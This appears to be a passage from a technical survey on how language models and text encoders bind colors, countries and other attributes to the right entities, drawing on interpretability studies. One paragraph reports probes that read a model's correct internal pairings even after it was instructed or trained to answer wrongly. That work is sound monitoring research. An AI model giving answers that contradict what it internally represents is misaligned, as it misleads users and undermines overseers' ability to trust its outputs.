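A head that copies the phone's color from "green" reads a state that cannot contain "big", because "big" comes later. That state can contain "phone", so it may still combine the object with one of its features. The earliest position where a single state could combine the object with all its features is "big" for the phone and "orange" for the table.

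The order of the adjectives therefore matters for testing the claim. A model with a merged state at "orange" could answer a question about the table's size from that state, without returning to "small". If a model's heads still read "small", that would be better evidence that it keeps the features separate. A question about the color is a weaker test, because "orange" is the obvious place to find the color in either case.

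A head that copies only color may be reading from a state that also contains size, because its value matrix can select part of a state. A merged state might hold color and size in something like separate slots, as in the arrangement that Wattenberg and Viégas describe, and one head could read the color while another read the size. Each head's output would look specific to one feature whether the source held one feature or both. To tell which, researchers would also have to examine the source, for example by changing the size information at "orange" and checking whether answers about size change.

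### Merged representations in "blue pencil"

GPT-2 Medium provides a fairer comparison because, in "blue pencil", the model could have copied the color to "pencil" and read it there later. Its mover heads still attend to "blue". This is stronger evidence for retrieval than a result from a sentence where the color can't be copied to the noun, although GPT-2 Medium answers only half of the questions correctly.

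It still does not show that the state at "pencil" lacks the color. That state could hold a copy that the model doesn't use, or one that helps direct the mover heads to "blue", as in the third account above. Pythia models do have heads that attend from a noun to the modifier before it, and "dog" in Phi-2 holds information that depends on "hot". A probe followed by a patch could determine whether the first "pencil" in GPT-2 Medium holds the color.

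GPT-2 Medium can read a property from a noun's state if the state contains it. In another task, Merullo and colleagues had the model complete sentences such as "The capital of France is". Heads at the last word attended to "France" and promoted "Paris", which the sentence does not contain. Early MLPs had added the relevant information at the country's position. Four of the seven main copying heads were also mover heads in the color task, so these four can copy either a learned fact from a noun's state or a color from an adjective's.

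The model can answer the question about the pencil by copying "blue" from the prompt, but the prompt about France doesn't contain "Paris", so the model has to get it from what it learned in training. "Hot dog" is different because the model needs a state that combines the two words. So evidence that a model retrieves colors separately doesn't conflict with evidence that it merges the words of a compound.

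A model also has little need to merge several features when the question is about only one. Researchers could instead describe a small orange table, a small green phone and a big orange lamp, and ask which object is small and orange. Neither adjective alone identifies the table, because the phone is also small and the lamp is also orange. A correct answer would not prove that the model has a merged representation, since it could look up the small objects and the orange objects separately and choose the one in both groups. But if changing the model's state at a single position altered both of the table's features together, that would be evidence for merging.

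Word order also affects how a model can find the color. In "the phone is green", "green" can attend to "phone", so the state at "green" can record which object it describes. An attention head that retrieves the phone's color could then match on that information directly. In "blue pencil", "blue" comes before the noun and can't attend to it, so this match isn't available. A model that handles both orders therefore needs either a link that works in both directions or more than one way to find the color.

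## How models link a shape to a color named after it

In "The square is green. The circle is blue.", each color comes after its shape, so the causal mask prevents the model's state at the noun from including the color. Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that the states at "square" and "green" instead each carry a tag for the same pair, and neither state has to contain the other word.

The paper's abstract gives the example of a "green square" and a "blue circle", but the experiments use sentences of the form "The square is green" and questions that give a color and ask for the shape. The order matters because the color comes first in "green square", so the model could copy it onto the noun and would have less need for a tag. The experiments don't show what a model does when the adjective comes first.

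Tags could work whether the color comes before or after the shape, though. In "green square", the model could tag the state at "green" as belonging to the first pair, and an attention head could copy that tag to the state at "square". In "The square is green", a head would copy the tag from "square" to "green".

### Content plus a tag

In this account, the state at a word is the sum of a content vector, which depends on the word, and a tag vector, which depends only on the pair:

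state at a color = f(color) + b(k)

state at a shape = g(shape) + c(k)

Here k is the pair's number, which Feng and Steinhardt call its binding ID. The vectors b(k) and c(k) can differ as long as the model treats them as a match. To answer "Which shape is green?", the model looks for the shape whose tag matches the one at "green".

Researchers cannot observe a tag directly, but they can estimate the difference between two tags. They average the state at the second shape over many texts and subtract the average state at the first shape. If the shapes vary at random, their contents cancel out, leaving c(2) − c(1). Adding this difference to the state at "square" and subtracting it from the state at "circle" should swap the two tags without changing the contents.

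| | Original tags | Shapes' tags swapped | Both sides swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| "square" | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| "green" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "circle" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "blue" | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Shape that matches "green" | square | circle | square |

Swapping the tags on one side should therefore reverse the model's answers, and swapping them on both sides should restore the original ones.

### Names and countries in LLaMA-30B

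Feng and Steinhardt ran their main experiments on LLaMA-30B, using names and countries. One text contains the statements "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", followed by a question about which city Bob lives in. To answer, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand and recall that the capital is Bangkok.

The researchers first replaced the whole state at "France" with the state at the first country in a text about other people, keeping the later states in the original text frozen. The capital of the new country became the likely answer to the question about Alice. The inserted state came from a sentence about someone else, so a model that used the person's name as the link should have failed to connect the new country with Alice. The link must be something that first pairs have in common, whoever they describe.

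They then swapped only the tags, using differences estimated from 500 samples. The table shows the model's accuracy when the cities in the original text are counted as correct.

| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Random guessing between the two cities would give an accuracy of 0.50. Accuracy after the swap was 0.03 or less, so the model almost always favored the other person's city. This means the swap redirected the link rather than just damaging it. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy stayed at 0.97 or higher.

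To calibrate these figures, the researchers subtracted each city's typical log probability before comparing the two, because the model tends to assign higher probability to countries that appear later in the text. The results therefore show which city the question made more likely relative to its typical probability, which is not always the city the model would have written.

LLaMA-65B also used the new links in further reasoning. In a harder task, the question added facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan", and the model had to name Elizabeth's favorite color from the country she lived in. Accuracy was 0.73 for the first person and 0.79 for the second. It fell to between 0.24 and 0.28 when the researchers swapped one side's tags and returned to 0.71 and 0.77 when they swapped both.

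### Tags taken from colored shapes

Feng and Steinhardt tested whether models use the same tags in different tasks, using texts with three people and three countries. They removed the differences between the tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance, and then added differences estimated from another task. They used the color tags from the shapes task for the names and the shape tags for the countries.

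| Source of the tags | Accuracy on names and countries |
|---|---|
| The same task | 0.88 |
| Both names first, then both countries | 0.87 |
| People and foods | 0.80 |
| Colors and shapes | 0.71 |
| People and short biographies | 0.47 |
| No tags added | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

Tags from colored shapes recover much of the accuracy, although a shape comes before its color and a name comes before its country. This reversal might explain part of the gap between 0.71 and 0.88, but the tasks also differ in their words and questions. The result shows that the states at colors and shapes contain usable tags, but it does not measure how well LLaMA-30B answers questions about shapes. The researchers also swapped tags within each task, and the answers changed as expected in most tasks.

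The second row of the table rules out the possibility that a tag only identifies a sentence. Such a tag couldn't link each person to the right country in "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively", because all four names are in the same sentence. Yet tags from texts like this worked almost as well as the task's own tags.

Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model, and their interventions worked better on larger models. These models are now old, and the largest Pythia has 12 billion parameters.

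### Labels copied onto options

In one task, a model read a list of options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", then had to classify a movie review by answering with the matching letter. LLaMA-30B could not do this, so Feng and Steinhardt used Tulu-13B, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

They prepared a second list with the letters swapped, "A: Negative" and "C: Positive". From it, they copied only the states at the end of each option, such as those at "ative" in "Negative" and the whitespace after it. Those tokens are the same in both lists, and "Negative" is the first option in both, so its content and tag should also be the same. Copying these states would therefore have made no difference if the model used tags, but it almost completely changed the answers to fit the second list.

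The state at the end of an option therefore contains the option's letter, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. Adjectives transfer to nouns in the same way. The word order matches too, because the letter comes before the option, as "red" comes before "square".

Word order alone does not determine which method a model uses. Names also come before countries, so the model could have copied "Alice" onto "France", but the experiments with replaced states indicate that it relied on tags. A model could use either method for "red square". It might learn to transfer the color because the two words are adjacent and form a phrase, as "hot" and "dog" do in Phi-2, but Feng and Steinhardt's experiments cannot show whether it does.

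### Order as the tag

In these texts, the first name always goes with the first country. The estimated difference between two tags therefore includes anything that distinguishes second items from first ones, and the tag might just be an item's position in the order.

Feng and Steinhardt tested whether the model used token positions. LLaMA and Pythia apply position information inside each attention calculation instead of adding it to the residual stream, so researchers can make a finished state appear to be elsewhere in the text. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names had almost no effect, and swapping those of the countries had a small effect. This shows that the model does not use a state's position to find the answer when it reads the question. But an earlier layer could have stored "first" or "second" in the state, and moving the state would not change that.

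Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for such a signal in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*. Each of their texts begins by placing seven objects in seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and so on) and ends with "Box Z contains the". For 1,000 texts, they collected Llama2-7B's states at the box's letter in that last phrase. They then searched for the directions in which the states varied most. In the middle layers, most clearly layer 8, the states lined up along one direction in the order the boxes had appeared.

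Moving a state along this direction changed the answer. In one text the objects were, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. One step from the first box produced "stone", two or three steps produced "map", and four produced "string", so "coat" never appeared. According to Dai and colleagues, some answers repeat and others are skipped because each place in the order covers a range along the direction, and a fixed step can stay within one range or jump over the next.

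To separate order from token position, they also added filler such as "I will find out that" to the beginning of a text, which moves every box to a later position but leaves their order unchanged. The value along the direction correlated strongly with the order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. They found similar directions in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5 and Pythia.

Another test used texts in which the objects and boxes were unrelated, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The order values of objects and boxes still correlated strongly, only slightly less than in the original texts. The signal therefore marks order whether or not two words are related, so the model must rely on something else to tell that an object is in a box.

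All of these measurements come from the question at the end. Dai and colleagues did not examine how the model's states at the words for the boxes and objects in the text encode order. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* summarizes later work that partly addresses this. That work found that the order signal forms in the middle layers at the words for the entities and then moves to the last token.

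Counting colors and shapes separately would be enough to match them in "red square and blue circle", but it would fail in "square and blue circle", where "blue" is the first color and "circle" is the second shape. The model would have to count whole descriptions instead. Dai and colleagues' texts pose a similar problem when they put several objects in one box. With seven objects in three boxes, objects were still usually closer to their own box than to the others along the direction, which suggests that the signal is not a simple count of one kind of word.

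### Three routes to an answer

Matching by order works well for two or three pairs but becomes unreliable in longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms*, published in October 2025, tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on lists of up to 20 groups and identified two other ways models make the link.

For example, in one text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In another, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the state at the last token from the run on the second text into the run on the first. They used the last layer before the model retrieves the answer, where the state encodes where to look but not the answer itself.

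| What the copied state specifies | Resulting answer | Name of the route |
|---|---|---|
| The second group | jam | Positional |
| The group with Ann | ale | Lexical |
| The word "pie" itself | pie | Reflexive |
| Nothing that changes the answer | tea | – |

With 20 groups, the positional route dominated at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the one that order indicated, so the model's information about position was only approximate. The lexical and reflexive routes were more precise and compensated for this.

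The researchers then built a formula to predict how likely the model was to choose each group:

score of group i = w · N(i; p, σ²) + u · [i = l] + v · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive routes. N is a bell curve centered on p. It spreads the positional score over neighboring groups and is widest for groups in the middle. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w, u and v come from fitting the formula to the model's behavior, and u and v can vary with the place in the list.

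The next table shows how closely versions of this formula matched Gemma-2-2B's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each sentence names a person, a kind of music and an instrument, in that order.

| Version | Asked for the person | Asked for the music | Asked for the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three routes | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical route | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive route | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
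| Exact order only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal chance for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Averaged over the three questions, the full formula scores 0.95 at predicting the model's answers. Exact order alone scores 0.44, which is worse than assuming that every group is equally likely. This comparison penalizes exact order heavily because a prediction that lands on a neighboring group gets no credit. Replacing the bell curve with an exact place while keeping the other two routes still scores about 0.85.

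The number of groups affected this more than the length of the text. Padding shorter lists with filler sentences to match the length of a 20-group list changed the results little. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical route weakened and the order signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

### Which route the word order allows

The lexical route works only if the answer's state contains the word given in the question. The mask allows this only if the answer comes after that word in the text. So the instrument, which comes last, depends on the lexical route, and the person, who comes first, depends on the reflexive route. The same reasoning applies to colors and shapes.

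| Text | Question | Can the answer's state contain the word in the question? |
|---|---|---|
| "The square is green" | What color is the square? | Yes |
| "The square is green" | Which shape is green? | No |
| "green square" | What color is the square? | No |
| "green square" | Which shape is green? | Yes |

Feng and Steinhardt's shapes task corresponds to the second row, and the pencil question for GPT-2 Medium corresponds to the third. In both rows, the model would need order or the reflexive route. For "green square", "square" could first attend to "green" and store a pointer to it. When the question mentions the square, the model could use that pointer to return to "green" and retrieve the color there.

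*Mixing Mechanisms* gives good evidence that the reflexive signal is a pointer rather than the answer itself. When the state copied from the other text referred to "cod", a word missing from the first text, the model relied on order instead of answering "cod". When the researchers copied the state from the next layer, the model gave the answer from the other text, so the state at that layer contained the answer.

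They also blocked attention in Gemma-2-2B to see where the pointer comes from. For questions such as "What is in Box Q?", where the answer comes before the box in the text, accuracy fell to 6% when the box in the question could not attend to its earlier mention or to the token after it. For questions in the other direction, such as which box the ball is in, accuracy was still 90% when the ball in the question could not attend to any of the objects or boxes in the text. The model can compute the lexical signal from the word in the question, but it has to get the reflexive signal from the text.

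None of the ten tasks requires a model to connect an adjective with the noun after it. The music task comes closest, with phrases such as "rock music", but "music" is the same in every group and the question connects "rock" with a person or an instrument. The account of "green square" is therefore an extrapolation from sentences about people, objects and places.

### When a pairing changes

A text can also change a pairing after stating it. Oh and Demberg (June 2026) studied how language models handle such changes in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then reads "Swap the items of Box S and Box R", followed by a question about what Box R contains. The model could update its record of all the boxes at the swap, or keep the original pairs and apply the swap only when it answers.

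Patching in Gemma-2-9B supported the second possibility. The model retrieved "sock" from its original place in the text, while information about the boxes passed through the swap instruction and the question. Replacing the state right after the swap had a limited effect, mainly on the box the swap example concerned. Replacing the state at the end of the question had a stronger, more consistent effect for all three boxes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (May 2026) similarly found that probes could not reliably read the contents of all the boxes from the last token's state in Llama-3.1-70B.

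Oh and Demberg traced the behavior in Gemma-2-9B to 38 of its 672 attention heads. When they replaced the outputs of the other heads with their averages, the model's accuracy was 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the intact model. Keeping random sets of 38 heads instead gave an accuracy of 0.34, which is about chance with three objects.

One group of these heads appears to match tags, as Feng and Steinhardt had speculated. To test this, Oh and Demberg estimated the tag differences within the queries and keys themselves. Shifting the tags in only the query or only the keys should make a head attend to another pair. Shifting both should leave attention where it was, because the tags would match again.

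| Change in Gemma-2-9B | Share of cases where attention moved to the other pair | Change in the other answer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Query shifted | 0.47 | 4.25 |
| Keys shifted | 0.31 | 3.51 |
| Both shifted | 0.12 | 1.57 |

The cancellation is the most informative result, because two changes that each merely disturbed the heads would be unlikely to undo each other. However, the cancellation is incomplete, and shifting the query moved attention in fewer than half of the cases. Shifting only the keys at the boxes moved attention in 42% of cases but hardly affected the answer, while shifting only the keys at the objects had a large effect on both attention and the answer.

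The same pattern was weak in Gemma-3-12B and did not hold in two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the Llama models, changing the keys produced most of the effect, and shifting the query as well did not cancel it. These models may use tags differently, or the averages may poorly capture the tags in their queries. The experiment used single-word objects and mainly one swap, and did not involve adjectives.

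### Traces of the previous pair

Tags explain how a model can keep pairs separate, but the state at one word can also contain information about another pair. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) begins with the example "The square is red. The circle is blue." and asks whether one position can represent both objects. Its experiments use longer texts, in which four sentences about each of eight characters imply a trait such as patience or courage.

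A probe trained on the states at the periods in Qwen3-32B could decode both the current character's trait and the previous character's. The probe's weights for the two were almost unrelated (correlation 0.11), so the model seems to store "this character is patient" and "the previous character was patient" separately. In the terms used here, the information about the previous character is leakage but not misbinding.

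The model used this extra information for questions about neighboring characters, such as who came after Alice. But for a question such as "What is the tall entity's name?", it relied on the states where the text describes that character, although a probe could also find the answer in the next character's states.

Some sentences require a model to make two pairings at one position. In "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", the model can't determine what Alice prepares until it reaches "food", which is also what Bob consumes. When a second sentence reversed the roles and used "drinks" instead of "food", most of the models that Bogdan and Lindsey tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, did poorly when asked what Bob prepares. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer correctly. Those two models must have a better method than the one found in Qwen3-32B, but the experiment does not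 show what it is. "Red square and circle" presents a milder version of the problem when "red" describes both shapes, because the model must pair one color with two shapes.

### Reading the pairs from the model's states

If tags mark pairs, researchers should be able to read from them what a model has connected, without asking it. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) did this with Tulu-2-13B in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, using texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favorite food.

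The researchers first trained four simple probes to detect names, countries, occupations and foods at each position. In "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the probes find two names and two occupations but don't show who has which occupation. A second step compares the tag at "nurse" with the tags at "Greg" and "Laura" and chooses the name whose tag is more similar. The output is a set of statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse), which the researchers call propositions.

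This requires separating the tags from everything else in the states. Feng and colleagues moved the tags of both pairs to their midpoint, which should leave the model guessing between two answers with a probability of 0.5 each. They then looked for small changes x at a name and y at its attribute that together restored the right answer. If F(x, y) is the probability of that answer, the useful combinations are in the matrix of its second derivatives:

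H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF(x, y)

If the model checks whether two tags match, the effect of a change at the name should depend on the change at the attribute. The matrix measures how strong this dependence is. Its 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120 in the residual stream, were enough to swap the links between people and countries. They also worked for texts with three people, although they came from texts with only two.

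Reading out three pairs was harder because the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second person from the third, even though swaps along the same directions changed the answers. The 50 directions may include some unrelated to tags or miss some that are related.

When the text described two people, the probes worked beyond the simple sentences they were trained on. They recovered most of the right pairs from short stories and from Spanish translations of those stories, scoring about as well as questioning the model directly. On the Spanish texts, however, they were clearly worse at getting all six pairs right, partly because the food probe transferred poorly.

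The probes also remained accurate when the model gave wrong answers. Feng and colleagues put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" at the start of the texts, and in another test they trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts incorrectly. In both cases, the states still contained the right pairs. A model can therefore link the right words and still answer incorrectly.

In a third test, the texts gave two people's genders and occupations, and some contradicted stereotypes about those occupations. Both the model's answers and the tag comparison were less accurate on these texts, but the tag comparison's accuracy fell much less. Some of the bias therefore enters when the model forms the link, and more enters when it answers. The same method could work on "red square and blue circle" with probes for colors and shapes, but Feng and colleagues tested only people and their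 attributes. Testing colors and shapes would require an additional check, because a model that copies "red" onto "square" would have the color at two positions, and matching tags would not show which position the model reads.

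## When a phrase changes the wrong noun in a text encoder

Researchers can use image generators to examine the state at one word separately from the rest of a text. A text encoder, usually a language model or part of one, produces a final state for every token in the prompt, and the image model uses these states to generate an image. Suppose researchers keep only the state at "dog" from the prompt "a green dog" and generate an image from it. If the dog is green, the encoder must have added the color to that state.

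Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, used this approach to study how words in a prompt affect each other's states. They first encode the whole prompt, so the words can influence each other as usual. They then choose a set S of tokens to keep and replace the states at all other positions:

state at position i = eᵢ if i is in S, otherwise pᵢ

Here eᵢ is the state from the full prompt. The replacement pᵢ comes from a text of only padding, the filler tokens that bring prompts to a fixed length. Because the replacement happens after encoding, the chosen states still contain anything they received from other words. Another model, Qwen2-VL-72B, then answers yes-or-no questions about the images, such as whether they show a table.

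Unlike a probe, this method shows that the next component can use the information. But it can miss information if a state encodes a color in a form that the image model ignores.

### Which tokens hold an item's meaning

Kaplan and colleagues divided 1,053 prompts into items. An item is a word or fixed expression, such as "teddy bear", that conveys one concept. "Broken mirror" counts as two items because "broken" only describes the mirror.

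With T5-XXL, the encoder in the FLUX image generators, at least one of an item's tokens was enough to produce an image of it in 89% of cases. Usually only one or two tokens were enough. T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produces a pelican. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", "Gate" alone produces the bridge. When the researchers removed the tokens that did not represent their item, 98% of the images that had matched their prompts still matched them.

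They also tested two encoders that have a causal mask.

| Encoder | Image generator | Direction | Where an item's meaning usually is | Pairs of items with influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL | FLUX | Both | One or two tokens, anywhere in the item | About 11% |
| Gemma | SANA | Left to right | Last token | 17.45% |
| CLIP | SDXL-Turbo | Left to right | Last token, but 55% of items have no such token | – |

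The last token's role in Gemma and CLIP follows from the causal mask. CLIP also concentrates information in a token at the end of the prompt. This token alone produced a matching image for 62% of prompts, compared with 73% for the full set of states. Isolating a noun works less well for CLIP because it removes the end token's information. *Magnet* similarly found that color information in CLIP's end and padding tokens significantly affects the generated color.

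### Whether "dog" contains "green"

To measure influence between items in a prompt, Kaplan and colleagues generated two images of each item, one from its states in the full prompt and one from its states when encoded alone. In "a pool by a table", the states at "pool" produce an image of a pool table, but "pool" encoded alone produces no table, so "table" must have changed the states at "pool".

In T5, this happened in about 11% of pairs. Some of this influence is appropriate because "old" should affect "man" in "an old man". When the researchers excluded pairs that belong together, unintended influence remained in 6.5% of cases.

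In "a green dog", Kaplan and colleagues found no visual information about green in the encoder's representation of "dog". The color seems to stay with "green" rather than transfer to "dog", so the image model has to retrieve it and connect it with the dog.

Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, provide further evidence for this. They replaced each word's state with its average state across unrelated sentences where it appeared in the same position. The new states keep the word's meaning and position but contain nothing about its neighbors. On a test of whether objects have the right attributes, FLUX.1 scored 55.1 with these states and 54.8 with the ordinary ones. If the model had relied on color information in the nouns' states, the score should have fallen.

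The color may still be present in T5's states at the nouns. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (Wang, Fan and Pan, 2026) trained small image models on prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". In T5's state at the second shape, the shape itself accounted for 37.5% of the variation, the spatial relation for 12.1% and the shape's own color for 4.7%. Despite color's small share, plots of the states showed clear groups by color within each relation.

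Blocking individual color words had little effect on these small models' images. That does not prove the models read the color from the noun. The data had only two colors and the two objects always differed in color, so when both colors were in the prompt, either one determined the other. The models did read the spatial relation from the noun. Changing the part of the noun's state that represented "lower left" moved the objects without changing their shapes or colors.

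Gemma provides clearer evidence of transfer. In "a black baseball hat with a flame decal on it", "black baseball" affected "hat" and "flame" affected "decal", but not the reverse. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that Gemma's higher rate of influence comes from reading in one direction, but this is not obvious, since the mask prevents later items from influencing earlier ones. The rate also includes appropriate influence, such as that of "black" on "hat", so it may reflect more transfer rather than more leakage.

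### Colors that reach the wrong noun in CLIP

CLIP's encoder can bring the wrong color to a noun. Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, measured how much each token contributes to another token's state:

contribution of j to i = ‖Σₕ aᵢⱼʰ vⱼʰ‖

Here aᵢⱼʰ and vⱼʰ are the attention weight and value vector of head h, and the bars denote the length of the sum. For "a green bench and a red car", "green" contributed substantially to "car" in the last layer.

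The researchers then examined 780 prompts about colors and 582 about textures, and counted the layers where the wrong adjective contributed more than the right one. CLIP had more such layers than T5, even though they checked both nouns in T5 and only the second in CLIP, where the mask prevents the second adjective from affecting the first noun. Some of these contributions may not be about color, since the state at "green" can hold other information by the last layer.

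CLIP passes on most of an adjective's information very early. In *TIE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026) hid an adjective from CLIP's attention in one layer at a time. Hiding it in the first layer increased the rate of missing concepts in the images by 58.5 percentage points, compared with only 1.0 for a middle layer. This resembles the early copying of "hot" in Phi-2. However, the intervention hides the adjective from every position that could attend to it, including the end token, so it does not isolate the transfer of information from adjective to noun.

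Attention in the first layer separates correct pairs from incorrect ones well, mainly because the words in correct pairs are closer together. In the smaller of two CLIP encoders, a randomly chosen correct pair had a higher attention score than an incorrect pair in 98% of comparisons. When Hong and colleagues compared only pairs whose words were equally far apart, this fell to 63% (chance is 50%). The encoder therefore seems to use some information besides distance, but not much.

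### A zebra at a bus station

Words that don't describe a noun can also change its meaning. When Kaplan and colleagues used the prompt "A standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", the image showed a striped pedestrian crossing, which is called a zebra crossing in Britain. The city context had introduced a different meaning of "zebra".

This error could arise in the encoder or in the image model. The encoder might put the wrong meaning into the state at "zebra". Or that state might still represent the animal, and the image model might produce the crossing when it combines "zebra" with "bus station".

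To find out, the researchers collected 110 prompts with this kind of error. They started from 30 relevant examples in earlier work and used GPT-4o to generate more. They kept only prompts whose intended meaning was unambiguous to human annotators but whose images showed another meaning. For each prompt, they then generated two images of the affected item:

- In one, they encoded the full prompt but kept only the states of the item.
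- In the other, they encoded only the item and its local modifiers, here "standing zebra".

The first image still showed the wrong meaning in 93% of cases, while the version encoded separately kept the intended one. The first image was generated from only the item's states and padding, so the image model had no direct access to "bus station". The wrong meaning must already have been in the states at the item's tokens.

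In "bats fly around a baseball stadium", the encoder's states for "bats" likewise produce images of baseball bats when the encoder receives the full prompt, and of animals when it receives only "bats fly". In both examples, the misleading words come after the noun, but they can still affect its states because T5 is bidirectional.

The 93% applies only to prompts that had already gone wrong, so it does not measure how often encoders make this error in ordinary use. In the remaining 7%, the error could come from states at other words or from the image model.

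### Replacing the item's states

The same comparison suggests a repair. Kaplan and colleagues encoded the full prompt, then replaced only the states at "standing zebra" with those from the phrase encoded alone. The table gives the percentage of prompts whose images showed the wrong meaning. It also includes RAG-Diffusion, an existing method that gives each item its own region of the image.

| Image generator | No repair | RAG-Diffusion | Item's states replaced |
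|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-Schnell | 94 | 43 | 14 |
| FLUX-dev | 79 | 39 | 20 |

The replacement removed 85% of the errors in FLUX-Schnell and 75% in FLUX-dev. The test with isolated items showed that the item's states were enough to produce the wrong meaning, and the replacement shows that most errors depend on those states even when the rest of the prompt is present. The remaining errors may come from other states, since "bus station" can still contain information it received from "zebra" during encoding.

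The repair also removes context that a noun may need. In "a bat beside a baseball glove", the glove makes clear which kind of bat is meant. If the replacement comes from "bat" alone, the image may show an animal. Kaplan and colleagues' figures do not measure this problem, because they selected prompts where the context had produced the wrong meaning. They also checked only whether the item had the intended meaning, not whether the rest of the image was still right.

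Keeping local modifiers reduces the loss, but it requires deciding which words belong with the noun. This is easy for "standing zebra", but "red square and circle" raises the binding problem again because "red" may or may not describe the circle.

The results from Spingarn and colleagues suggest that losing context may do little harm for many image prompts. When they removed context from every word at once, FLUX.1 still gave objects the right attributes about as often as before. However, they preserved each word's position, which helps the image model distinguish "a white box on a black box" from "a black box on a white box". A noun encoded in a shorter phrase may have a different position from the one it has in the full prompt.

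In some prompts, the context does not show which meaning a word has. In "a crane in the field", "crane" could be a bird or a machine. Kaplan and colleagues let the user choose, then inserted states that represented the chosen meaning. The images matched the choice in 95% of cases.

### Encoders and models that generate text

In a model that generates text, the causal mask would prevent the zebra error in this form, because "zebra" comes before "bus station". Some of the other errors would still be possible. In "a businesswoman on a runway", T5's state at "runway" produces a fashion runway, while in "a businessman on a runway" it produces an airport runway. The person comes first in both phrases, so a left-to-right model could also pass information about the person to "runway".

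Kaplan and colleagues tested Google's Nano-Banana, a closed image generator, on the same 110 prompts and on versions with a neutral context, such as "football stadium" instead of "baseball stadium". In 26% of cases, the neutral version gave the intended meaning and the original did not. This rose to 42% when the ambiguous word came after the misleading one, which is consistent with a stronger influence on later words. The researchers attribute the leakage to the encoder, but they could examine only the finished images, so it might come from another part of the system.

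The distinction between encoders and text-generating models is becoming less sharp. FLUX.2 Klein encodes prompts with Qwen3-4B, and Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, according to *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026). Both encoders can also generate text. When Spingarn and colleagues removed context from Qwen3's states, FLUX.2's attribute score fell from 66.8 to 49.5, unlike the score of FLUX.1, which uses T5. FLUX.2 therefore seems to use information that words receive from their neighbors. Its score for drawing two objects also fell, from 92.7 to 58.9, so part of the drop in the attribute score may come from missing objects rather than adjectives on the wrong nouns.

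A language model uses a noun's state differently when it generates text than when it serves as a text encoder. In the FLUX and SANA experiments, the image model reads the encoder's final states, so replacing them after encoding can correct the result. In text generation, later tokens read information from the noun in every layer, so replacing its state after the last layer would be too late to affect the answer.

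In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) tested an earlier replacement in the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. A typical prompt contained "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank." and asked whether the bank was a geographical feature or a financial institution. Unrelated sentences around the clue made the model less accurate. The researchers ran the prompt without those sentences, saved the state at "bank" from a layer in the first half of the model, and inserted it at the same layer when running the full prompt. This improved accuracy much more than adding random noise to the state did.

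A repair counted as successful if it gave the right answers at any of the layers tried, so the result shows what is possible rather than what one fixed method would achieve. A practical repair would have to identify the affected word and a suitable layer in advance. The choice of layer matters because later tokens seem to get the information they use from "bank" in the middle layers. Blocking attention to the fishing-rod sentence in early layers lowered accuracy, but blocking it after about halfway through the model had no effect.

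This supports the idea that a noun's own state can hold the wrong meaning in a text-generating model too. But the two problems are nearly opposite, because "bank" had not taken in enough of the relevant context by the time the model needed it to answer the question, whereas "zebra" had taken in context that should not have changed it. Encoding "bank" alone would remove the fishing rod, the only clue to its meaning.

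Neither experiment shows whether a chat model that reads "red square and blue circle" and calls the circle red has stored red at "circle". Researchers could test this by patching in the state at "circle" from a run where the model reads only "blue circle". If the model still answered "red", it might be reading that color directly from the first adjective, and correcting the state at the noun would not help.

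## When a word influences text it does not describe

In the zebra example, "bus station" changed the encoder's states at "zebra". When a model generates text, a word in the prompt can also affect words it does not describe, including ones the model writes much later. Gonen and colleagues named this semantic leakage in 2024, using the example of the man who likes yellow and becomes a school bus driver.

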